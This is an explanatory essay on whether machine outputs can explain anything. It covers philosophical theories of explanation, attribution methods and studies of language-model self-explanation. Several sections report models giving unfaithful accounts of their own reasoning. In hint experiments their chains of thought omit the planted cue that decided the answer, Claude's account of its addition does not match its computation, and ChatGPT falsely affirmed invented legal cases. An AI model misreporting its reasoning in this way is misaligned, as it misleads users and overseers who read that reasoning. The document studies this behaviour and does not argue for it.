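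Mancoridis and colleagues also tested models for consistency by asking each one for an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, whether the result was an example. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about 32 per cent of cases, compared with only about 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length before answering. This suggests that newer training methods had already removed much of this inconsistency. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a different test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had written.

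All these models are several generations old, so their percentages should not be applied to current models. The same caution applies to an example in *CORE* (2025) about the rational root theorem. Under this theorem, if a fraction in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, its numerator divides the constant term and its denominator divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o recalled the theorem correctly but misapplied it, giving the wrong judgement when the researchers swapped numerator and denominator. *CORE* took the example from exercises the model had failed, so it illustrates the gap between recalling a theorem and applying it but doesn't show how common that gap is.

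Two papers from 2026 suggest that the gap may be hard to close, or at least hard to measure. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* proposes testing whole families of problems that can grow without requiring a new skill. For instance, if Ann is older than Bob and Bob is older than Carl, then Ann is older than Carl, and one can add any number of people. The paper concludes that a model can score higher by solving a wider range of such problems without being competent across the family. This standard is strict, because most people would make mistakes with 200 names if they couldn't write anything down, and those mistakes wouldn't show that they don't know what "older" means.

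*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that some reasoning consists only of imitating the principles of reasoning, and that people reason this way too when they use rules they don't fully understand. Clancey's physicians, for example, followed rules they could not justify. On this view, models can solve many problems without understanding them, but their reasoning remains brittle and prone to mistakes that common sense would prevent.

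### Old explanations, new cases and new laws

None of these tests involved asking a current model why something happens in nature and comparing its answer with the known causes. They give only indirect evidence about such explanations, and the strength of that evidence depends on how far the explanation goes beyond what people have already written.

Text can be enough for a language model to give an explanation that people have already published. A model trained on accounts of the pneumonia project can repeat the intensive-care explanation. If that explanation is true, the answer meets the content requirement, whether or not the model understands it. But the model could just as easily repeat a weak explanation from its sources, such as the claim that bacteria eat glucose.

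Applying a known explanation to a new case takes more than knowing the explanation. A model may define the sunk cost fallacy perfectly and still be wrong about why a friend keeps putting money into a failing restaurant. Anthropic's experiments with swapped concepts in Claude showed that models can apply knowledge to new questions to some extent. But neither those experiments nor the failure rates from 2025 show how often a current model's explanation of a new case is right, so the person asking has to check it against the facts of the case.

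The evidence is weakest for explanations that nobody has given before. The orbit experiments show that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind the data, and that it can represent the right force if people restrict it suitably. But people chose the restriction and recognized the force because Newton had already described it. For a phenomenon that nobody has explained, they would have to guess which restriction to impose, then test whether the quantity they found in the network was a cause or just a useful summary of the data.

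## Whether a model's account of its own answer is true

A language model can contain the information that spiders have eight legs but none about how it arrived at the answer "8". If someone asks why it gave that answer, it generates a text about its own output, called a self-explanation. This text may be true about spiders but false about the computation, or the other way round.

### Sentences that justify a bird's name

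This problem came up before large language models existed. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a network that names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence starting with "because". They distinguish three kinds of sentence:

- A **definition** depends only on the species. Every picture of a downy woodpecker gets the same sentence about a red spot on the head, even if this particular bird has none.
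- A **description** depends only on the picture. A western grebe is a large bird with a white neck and a black back, but so is a Laysan albatross.
- An **explanation** mentions features that are visible in the picture and also set the species apart, such as the grebe's red eye.

To get explanations, Hendricks and colleagues trained the network on part of a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species, with five sentences that people had written about each picture, and kept other pictures for testing. Training minimized

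L − λ · (average of p(C | s))

The first term, L, is large when the network predicts people's words badly, so minimizing it keeps the text close to the picture. The second term rewards class-specific features. The network generates a sentence s, and another network, given only s, estimates the probability p(C | s) that it describes the right species C. "A white bird with grey wings" gets a low reward because it fits many species.

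This training doesn't compare the sentence with the steps that led to the label. Hendricks and colleagues chose this deliberately. They distinguish "introspection", which might cite the high activation of a certain filter in the network, from "justification", which cites the bird's red eyes, and they consider justification more useful to people who don't know how such networks work. The generated sentences therefore explain why the bird counts as a grebe, but not necessarily why the network called it one.

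Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 pictures. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, but a version that was given only the species label came close, at 2.92. Much of what makes such a sentence convincing apparently comes from knowing the species.

The label can also lead the network to mention features that are not in the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues told the network that a cliff swallow was a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, it mentioned colours that the pictured bird did not have. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) found that such errors were common. When people checked the sentences for 2,000 pictures, only about half of those from the earlier system were correct in every phrase. The paper added a program that looks for each phrase in the picture and picks the best of 100 candidate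 sentences, which raised the share to about 60 per cent. Because the program checks sentences only against the picture, it makes them more accurate but no more faithful to the classifier.

### The argument that the information is missing

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the same gap exists in every self-explanation by a language model. His argument has four steps:

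1. A model produces an answer by predicting one token after another.
2. If someone asks for an explanation, the model produces that text in the same way, by running again.
3. Information about how it produced the answer, such as the activations involved, is not accessible to it while it writes.
4. So the text cannot reflect that process, however convincing it sounds.

Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He contrasts them with LIME and SHAP, methods that calculate explanations from the model's actual behaviour. He thinks exoplanations can still be useful, because someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula usually needs to know what the formula does, and an account of the network's neurons would only confuse them.

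One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. This shows the harm that a confident answer can do. But the reply was a false statement about the world, so it is not evidence about whether ChatGPT could describe its own computation.

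The third step is the one that experiments can test, and Sarkar himself states it conditionally ("if"). There is some reason to doubt it, because a transformer writing a new token can draw on activations it computed for earlier tokens in the conversation, including those of its answer. Part of the information is therefore available, although the model may not use it.

A self-explanation could also be faithful without such access. Someone who sees a schoolchild add two numbers on paper can guess that the child carried the 1, and will usually be right. Finding that a self-explanation matches the computation therefore doesn't establish whether the model had access to the computation or guessed well.

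### Hints that change the answer

Most tests of faithfulness examine the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models write before they answer. Developers hope to notice unwanted behaviour by reading this text, which works only if the text is faithful.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' accounts of their own answers are often untrue. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), they found that models took their answers from superficial cues in the prompt, such as a supposed expert's suggested answer, and used the chain of thought to rationalize those answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues (not the group that compared versions of SHAP) tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of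 the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases from step 3 that pass step 4. There were 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had almost no relation to its rate.

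Young judged the texts in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program first searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three language models judged only the texts without them. The results differ a great deal:

| Hint | Rate with Claude as judge | Rate with the word search |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
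| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A word search found mentions of the professor in nearly all the texts, but Claude found that only about half relied on his opinion. In many of the others, the model presumably mentioned him and then gave different reasons. Such a text discloses the hint but still gives a wrong impression of what decided the answer.

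The wording of the hint seems to matter too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the tests and that his judge was more lenient. He also asked each question only once without a hint, so models may have switched some answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. The rates are better for comparing models within his study than for estimating how often a given model is faithful.

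Users often see only a short answer that follows the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The count doesn't establish Young's conclusion that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But people who read only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

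Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is south of Y and, separately, whether Y is south of X. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. But when the researchers reversed the question, it still answered "no" 63 per cent of the time. In their example, the reasoning it gave was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

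Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions and counted a pair as unfaithful only if the contradiction was frequent and fitted a general bias towards "yes" or "no". GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5 per cent, compared with 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The researchers acknowledge that a change of wording might lead a model to recall different facts, but they still favour rationalization as the explanation, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

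These models are no longer current. A low rate also does not prove faithfulness, because two answers can agree with each other while both misdescribe the computation. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether that happens.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports such a comparison. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They then traced which internal features had contributed to the answer, and found two paths working in parallel:

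- One path estimated the size of the sum, at around 92.
- The other worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

Together, these give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

The researchers also checked that the model uses the last-digit feature. The same feature was active when the model completed the year in a reference to a journal article. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998 instead of 1995.

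Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. On this view, the model's explanation is plausible because it imitates what people write, but unfaithful because the model calculates differently. Sarkar's third step would also predict this result. The example shows that the model did not use information about its computation, but leaves open whether it could have.

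In another example, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. Its chain of thought mentioned the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. These are individual cases, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts. The method could therefore miss a calculation, but the two paths it found for addition are less likely to be an artifact of the method.

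### Noticing and describing internal states

If Sarkar's third step is right, a model should be able to report only what it could infer about its internal state from the text of the conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this. The researchers add the direction for a concept to a model's activations, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant". They then ask the model whether it notices an injected "thought" and, if so, what it is about. Nothing in the conversation mentions the concept.

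*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a later version of the test, in which the model is told that half the trials are controls without an injection. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore be wrong half the time. The model also has to name the right concept.

Some models can sometimes report their own internal states accurately. In one trial, the researchers injected the concept of text in capital letters into Claude Opus 4.1, and it reported an injected thought and identified it correctly. Claude reported the injection at once, before it had written anything about capital letters, so it could not have inferred the injection by reading related words in its own answer. The report must have depended on the activations themselves.

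This is evidence against the claim that such information is never accessible. But it only weakly supports self-explanations, because noticing a foreign concept is much easier than describing how several steps led to an answer. Even successful reports may contain inventions. Claude added that the thought seemed "overly intense", and the researchers suspect the prompt encouraged this embellishment.

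Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach models to describe themselves. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the right answers to three kinds of question:

- What kind of text makes a certain internal feature active?
- How would the output change if someone replaced certain activations?
- How would the output change if someone removed part of the prompt, such as "Hint: B"?

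They then trained several models on tens of thousands of these answers. The third kind of question is about exactly what was missing from the unfaithful texts in the hint experiments.

Li and colleagues expected a model to describe its own internals better than other models could. They report evidence of this for all three kinds of question. The table gives results for the first kind, where every model had to describe the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. The scores for features measure agreement with existing labels. Those for whole activations measure how well the description predicts where in a text the pattern is active:

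| Model giving the description | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The larger model did worse despite being more capable, so general knowledge does not account for the whole difference. But the closely related model did about as well as the model itself, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from any special relation a model has to itself.

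Training clearly helped the model describe features, but the experiment made the task easier than ordinary self-explanation. The researchers took a pattern from the model and inserted it into the prompt as if it were a word. The trained model had to interpret this pattern, but not find out which patterns had produced one of its answers. Training had also changed the model, so strictly speaking it was describing an earlier version of itself. It can also only learn to be as accurate as the methods that supplied the answers it was trained on.

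### People's reasons and a model's reasons

People are not always right about their own reasons either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little or no access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often pick a cause that seems plausible to them, as an outside observer would.

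In both the stockings experiment and the hint tests, something affects the choice, and the person or model gives a different reason. Claude's account of how it did the sum also resembles the shoppers' answers, since it relies on a general idea of how people add.

Sarkar points out that people's explanations of their behaviour rarely mention neurons and still serve everyday purposes. So a critic cannot reject all self-explanations by models just because some are unfaithful or because none describes the underlying mechanism. But the comparison with people does not make the models' explanations more reliable. It is also limited, because a shopper's theory about shoppers comes from being one, while a model's theory about addition describes how people add, which differs from how the model does it.

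An unfaithful self-explanation can still be a good explanation of something else. These examples separate the two questions:

| Self-explanation | Does it match how the answer arose? | Is it true about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| "6 and 9 make 15, so I carried the 1" | No | Yes, the method shows why the sum is 95 |
| "India is north of the equator and Argentina south of it" | Doubtful | Yes |
| "I chose B because the professor believes it", where B is wrong | Yes | No, B is not the answer |
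| "This is a grebe because it has a red eye", where no red eye is visible | Unknown | No |

The first example meets the content requirement as an explanation of arithmetic. Anyone can check the steps, and they would be just as good if they came from a textbook. Similarly, a true statement about a grebe's red eye helps a bird watcher no matter which pixels the classifier used. In both cases, the fact must be real and the reasons given for it must be true and relevant.

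A faithful account matters when the reader cannot check the reasons. A doctor might ask why a model recommends a drug, and the model might cite a trial result that she has no time to look up. If the recommendation came from a remark in the patient's notes, the model may have cited the trial only because it supported the drug. Gemini's answers about the river and the salt flat show how easily a model can produce an argument for whichever answer it gives. A plausible reason that nobody has checked therefore adds little support to the recommendation.

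## Whether the explainer must understand, or the recipient can supply the knowledge

When a physician gives a colleague a reason, the colleague normally assumes that the physician understands it. Under the explainer requirement, such understanding is a condition of explaining, so nobody can explain something they don't understand. None of the theories of explanation discussed so far includes this condition. Its supporters can instead appeal to what people do when they explain, or to what a listener may ask next.

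### Explaining as an act

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), the philosopher Peter Achinstein started from the act of explaining. On his account, a person who answers a question explains something only if the person

- intends the answer to make it understandable;
- believes that the answer is correct;
- intends people to understand it by coming to know that the answer is correct.

The same words can explain something on one occasion and not on another. A doctor who tells a patient "You stopped taking your medicine" may be explaining a relapse or just scolding. So Achinstein treated an explanation as a proposition paired with a type of act.

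If he is right, a program without beliefs or intentions explains nothing, even when it prints a true and relevant sentence. But this requirement has little to do with knowledge of the world. A seventeenth-century physician who wrongly blamed a fever on bad air did explain it, because he believed his answer and wanted to make the fever understandable. A program could contain every fact in medicine and still explain nothing if it had no intentions.

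The intentions can also belong to the people who made a program. Programmers who write canned text usually want it to make something understandable, as the author of a leaflet does. Such intentions don't account for a language model's answer about a new patient, because no person composed the answer.

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sets aside Achinstein's theory because he thinks it lacks any objectivity. That is a little harsh, since Achinstein has separate standards for whether an explanation is correct or good. But a critic who cares mainly about correctness can apply such standards without asking what the speaker intended.

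### Follow-up questions

People often miss a step in an explanation or want to know what would happen in a slightly different case, and someone who has only memorized the answer cannot help them. This may mean that an explainer has to understand the subject.

The philosopher Alison Hills has described what such understanding involves. According to Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, she requires a correct belief about the reason and six abilities, which the asthma case can illustrate:

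| Ability | In the asthma case |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow a doctor's account of the intensive care |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tell a patient about it without medical terms |
| Infer the result from the reason | Conclude from the better care that more asthmatics survived |
| Infer the result of a similar reason | Say what would probably have happened if only half of them had received this care |
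| Give the reason for the result | Mention intensive care when someone asks why they survived |
| Give the reason for a similar result | Say why asthmatics did worse at a hospital that sent them home |

Páez describes a man who lacks most of these abilities. The man has often heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the earth, but has never thought about how. He can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted as violently as Krakatoa did in 1883. Páez concludes that the man knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why.

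Still, the man's sentence is true, and if he repeats it to a physicist who hasn't heard the news, the physicist can work out the rest. The man's ignorance matters only when his listener needs more than the sentence. Similarly, a physician who knew what steroids do to the immune system did not need MYCIN to justify its steroids rule.

The argument also does not rule out machines, because a machine might answer follow-up questions well. Experiments have shown that language models can define a concept and then misapply it, so varied questions are a sensible test. If a model passed, a critic would have to argue that it lacks the belief that Hills also requires. If it failed, people would have less reason to trust its first answer, though that answer could still be correct.

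### Textbooks and a teacher who does not believe

A textbook has no intentions and can't answer a question it doesn't already cover, but students find explanations in it. Someone who thinks the explainer must understand can reply that the textbook's authors understood the subject and that the book only passes on their explanation. The same reply applies to many machine outputs, including XPLAIN's answers about digitalis and a language model's summary of a published account.

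The reply does not apply to a text that nobody understood before it appeared. Suppose no one knows the cause of a disease, and a printing error turns a false sentence about the cause into a true one. The sentence meets the content requirement, but readers have no reason to believe it until they find evidence elsewhere. A new explanation from a language model deserves more trust than a misprint only to the extent that the model is reliable on questions of that kind.

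In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, a devout creationist who teaches at a primary school. Stella recognizes that the scientific evidence supports evolution and considers it her duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, and therefore doesn't know it. Lackey argues that Stella's pupils still come to know it from her, because what she tells them is reliable regardless of what she believes.

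Suppose a pupil asks Stella why people and chimpanzees have similar skeletons, and she answers that they share an ancestor. Most people would say that she has explained the similarity, but on Achinstein's definition she has not, because she doesn't think the answer is correct. Achinstein could reply that she is only reporting the biologists' explanation, but the pupil learns the same thing either way.

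The example is a weaker objection to the argument from follow-up questions, because Stella may understand evolutionary theory very well and answer everything her pupils ask. It also concerns knowledge rather than understanding, and a child can know that humans evolved without understanding how. For machines, the example suggests that people can learn from a system that believes nothing if its output is reliable. Stella is reliable because she follows the scientific evidence. A language model needs something else to make it reliable, such as a check of its answers against good sources.

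The word "explanation" covers both something people do and something a text can contain. A person who gives an explanation chooses an answer for a listener, offers it as correct, and can reasonably be expected to help if it is unclear. The requirement that the explainer understand the subject is plausible for this activity but not for texts, because a misprinted sentence can state the cause of a disease although nobody meant it to. So people may find explanations in what machines print even if no machine ever gives one.

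### Evidence that links a model to the world

Many outputs, such as attributions and bare predictions, are not explanations even in this weaker sense. Some philosophers think people can use them to build explanations, but disagree about what people must know to do so.

Sullivan (2022) argues that people can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing how the model works inside. She thinks understanding is mainly limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls link uncertainty. One of her cases is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two groups of people live on a grid, and anyone with too few neighbours from their own group moves. The neighbourhoods can become strongly segregated even if everybody would be content to live in a local minority. How a programmer implements the model doesn't affect what people can learn from it about cities,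 but they do need evidence that real people choose homes in roughly this way.

One objection to the comparison with neural networks is that people can ignore Schelling's code because they already know his rule, which fits into a sentence and describes what drives the result. No such sentence is available for a neural network. Strong evidence that its predictions are right doesn't supply one, as Beisbart points out with another of Sullivan's examples, the Deep Patient model. Deep Patient predicts diseases quite successfully from electronic health records, but a doctor who sees a prediction still doesn't understand why the patient has the disease. The doctor would at least have to find out which parts of the record were decisive.

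Beisbart sets out what is missing by writing a network's weather forecast as an argument:

1. At noon, temperature and pressure had certain values.
2. Their later values depend on the values at noon in the way the network's function f computes.
3. So in the evening they will have certain other values.

The second premise may be true, but nobody can tell whether f contains a law or describes a mechanism. In a conventional weather simulation, programmers build in the Navier–Stokes equations, so they know that it relies on laws. Beisbart thinks that to understand why a storm occurred, a scientist must have a largely correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and be able to draw conclusions from it. Someone who has only trained and run a network has no explanation to accept.

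Beisbart considers an apparent exception. In 2023 Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

Beisbart is more positive about networks that people run many times. Knüsel and Baumberger gave a machine-learning model of the climate (not a neural network, though Beisbart thinks one would also work) data with and without the human influence on the earth's energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only with that influence, which suggests that the influence caused the warming. The inference works only if no other cause changes along with the one the researchers vary, and they must already know a good deal about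 the climate to be sure that none does.

One could object that Beisbart's standard is about what scientists know, so it can't show that a network lacks an explanation. He agrees that a network might contain one. He accepts that success over an extremely broad range of cases might be evidence that it does, but thinks present networks succeed over too narrow a range. Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiments support his caution, because their network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law.

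### Hypotheses that people can test

Boge and Mosig place more weight on what researchers do with an output. They argue that outputs typically aren't explanations but can help scientists reach one as part of a larger research process. They use the history of scurvy to show why a reliable connection isn't enough for an explanation. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration. Yet the cure kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until chemists identified vitamin C.

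An attribution is in the same position as the lemons until someone proposes a reason for it and tests the reason against rivals. Boge and Mosig measure how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E with a formula from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

All the probabilities are conditional on existing evidence. The result is 1 if H explains E perfectly and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

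The asthma term can show how this works, with aggressive treatment as one hypothesis and earlier care as its rival. Suppose researchers find hospitals that gave asthmatics only the usual treatment, and let E be the finding that asthmatics there did no better than other patients. If E has a probability of 0.9 under the treatment hypothesis and 0.1 under the rival, and both hypotheses start at 0.5, then

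power of the treatment hypothesis = (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8

The rival scores −0.8. After the finding, the probability of the treatment hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

This calculation compares only explanations that somebody has thought of, so 0.9 is far too high if a third factor was responsible. Critics can also object that people do all the explaining here, since they propose the hypotheses and design the test. Boge and Mosig reply that scientists need background knowledge to interpret any model, so the difference is one of degree. That difference can still be large, because Newton's law gives what a force depends on, while the asthma term is only an amount to subtract from a score.

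### Learning what causes what

Some machine-learning methods produce claims about causes directly. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, argues that these methods can give scientists real explanations, at least on causal theories such as Woodward's. Researchers first need a graph of which variables affect which, and then they estimate how strong each effect is. Neural networks can help with both steps.

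Data can sometimes show which way causation runs. Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a timer are each correlated with wet grass, but not with each other. If wet grass caused both, or if one caused the other by way of the grass, rain and the sprinkler would normally be correlated. So rain and the sprinkler must each cause the wet grass. With only two variables, this method can't show which causes the other.

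Other methods always return a complete graph, but they make mistakes. One trains a neural network for each candidate graph to generate artificial data, and another network tries to tell the artificial data from the real data. The method selects the graph whose data are hardest to tell apart from the real data. In one test, it found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. It also included one false arrow in 95 runs, so an arrow that appears in most runs can still be false.

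Buijsman accepts that such methods rely on assumptions about causes that observational data cannot confirm. The main objection to calling the result a machine's explanation is that the people who choose these assumptions supply the knowledge of the world. Scientists who work without machine learning rely on such assumptions too, so the objection does not show that the resulting graph is wrong. Ordinary prediction models are less suitable. Researchers can extract causal equations from some of them, but the equations may omit a common cause or even violate physical laws such as conservation of energy. Buijsman regards them as starting points for an explanation.

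### Simplifications that help people understand

If explanations have to be true, the simple model that LIME fits to a neural network seems to fail, because the network doesn't compute a weighted sum of a few features. Páez avoids this problem by no longer tying understanding to explanation. A subway map distorts distances between stations and the positions of tunnels, but it helps passengers understand the subway system as long as the lines, stations and connections are right. Similarly, he asks that a simplified model be as faithful as possible, come with a clear statement of its limits and suit the people who use it.

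One objection is that false accounts often prevent understanding. Páez quotes the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. This person doesn't understand why his house burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Newton's theory is strictly false, but the engineer can still understand why the bridge collapsed.

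The cases differ in what the falsehood affects. Newton's theory is almost exactly right about the forces on a bridge, while the story about vandals is wrong about what it is supposed to explain. The subway map, too, would mislead someone who used it to decide whether to walk. A simplification can therefore support understanding only if it is accurate about the dependence the person is asking about.

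The philosopher Will Fleisher defends LIME in a similar way, by comparing it to idealized models in science. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P and volume V of n moles of gas to its temperature T, where R is a constant. It ignores the attraction between molecules, and the space they take up. The van der Waals equation corrects for both:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a and b are constants for each gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a per cent. Students who learn only the simpler law still understand something about gases. Fleisher thinks LIME's falsehoods can have the same benefits. They make the account simple enough to grasp, mark features as unimportant by setting them to zero, and direct attention to one pattern among many. In a well-known example, LIME showed that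 an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

But physicists also know where the gas law breaks down. When the same carbon dioxide is squeezed into half a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure of about 50 bar and the van der Waals equation about 40. Someone reading a LIME attribution usually doesn't know where it stops being accurate. A zero in the attribution may also be a mistake, just as the imitation model in Rudin's example wrongly pointed to race. Fleisher's comparison shows that an unfaithful model can help people understand a system, but finding out whether a particular one does requires tests like those physicists have carried out on gases.

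### The comparison with human reasons

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli replies to such demands that people's explanations are no more complete. When a council bans tall buildings, it is usually enough to hear that the councillors wanted to protect recreational areas and thought the ban would do so, and nobody asks for scans of their brains. Zerilli argues that if an explanation of a machine's decision has a similar form and lets people predict what the system will do, it is often good enough for judging whether the decision was justified.

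Zerilli imagines a network that assesses prisoners who apply for parole. Suppose someone describes it as trying to predict new crimes and as "believing" that prisoners are high-risk if their offence rates above 8 out of 10 and they are over 21. If the network uses only this rule, anyone can predict that it will classify an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 as low-risk. To judge whether the rule is fair, they also need to know something about sentencing. Zerilli therefore expects the recipient to supply knowledge of the subject.

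He treats successful prediction as a check that the stated reasons are the real ones. Rudin's example is a serious problem for this check, because two different sets of reasons can predict the same decisions. A rule based on offences and age might match a network's output almost perfectly even though the network relied on a prisoner's address. The prisoner would then not know there was something to challenge. People's stated reasons have the same weakness, which is one reason courts let lawyers question witnesses.

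Zerilli also assumes that machines are too simple to deceive anyone. This is reasonable for the networks he writes about, which classify cases. Language models, however, often leave out the hint that decided their answer when they explain it. This need not be deception, but it means that people can't take a model's stated reasons in good faith just because it is a machine.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, extends the comparison to experts, whose explanations are often reconstructions made after the fact. In one of the studies he cites, chess players who had found a familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first. Oh argues that people accept experts' judgements because they have proved reliable, and could accept simplified explanations of a model on the same terms once researchers have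 tested them. That is reasonable as long as researchers test the explanations themselves, because a chess master's record is a good reason to trust his next move but no evidence that his account of how he found it is true.

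## How people judge and use machine explanations

Oh proposes testing explanations, which usually means showing them to people. Researchers may ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how well they feel they understand the system. They may also test whether people can predict what the system will do, or whether they make better decisions with its help. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 user studies and lists further measures, such as trust and fairness.

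One explanation can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, a hospital's program might rate an asthmatic with pneumonia as low-risk and print: "The model compared this patient's age, heart rate and medical history with those of thousands of earlier patients."

| Measure | How researchers test it | How the sentence would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask whether the explanation was helpful | Well, because it is clear and sounds thorough |
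| Felt understanding | Ask people how well they understand the system | Well, because every word is familiar |
| Ability to predict the system | Have people guess its output for new cases | Badly, because it doesn't mention which features raise the risk |
| Quality of decisions | Compare people's decisions with the right answers | Badly, because nothing in it draws attention to asthma |

People can also predict a system's output correctly and still use it badly. A doctor who reads the pneumonia model's asthma term can predict how a history of asthma changes the score, and might still send the patient home. People also don't always notice when they have learned something. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey, cites a study in which explanations that showed a model's workings improved people's understanding of the model but had no significant effect on how well they felt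 they understood it.

### A questionnaire about causes

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller proposed a questionnaire called the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019). "Causability" is their word for how well an explanation helps its user understand causes. They modelled the questionnaire on the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986 to measure how easy a product is to use. The user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

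As an illustration, a doctor in Ottawa rated the Framingham risk tool, which estimates a person's risk of coronary artery disease over ten years from features such as age, cholesterol and smoking. In shortened form, the statements and ratings were:

| Statement | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The data covered all the relevant known causes in enough detail | 3 |
| 2. The explanations made sense in my work | 5 |
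| 3. I could ask for more or less detail | 5 |
| 4. I could follow the explanations without help | 5 |
| 5. The explanations helped me understand what causes what | 5 |
| 6. I could connect the explanations with what I know | 3 |
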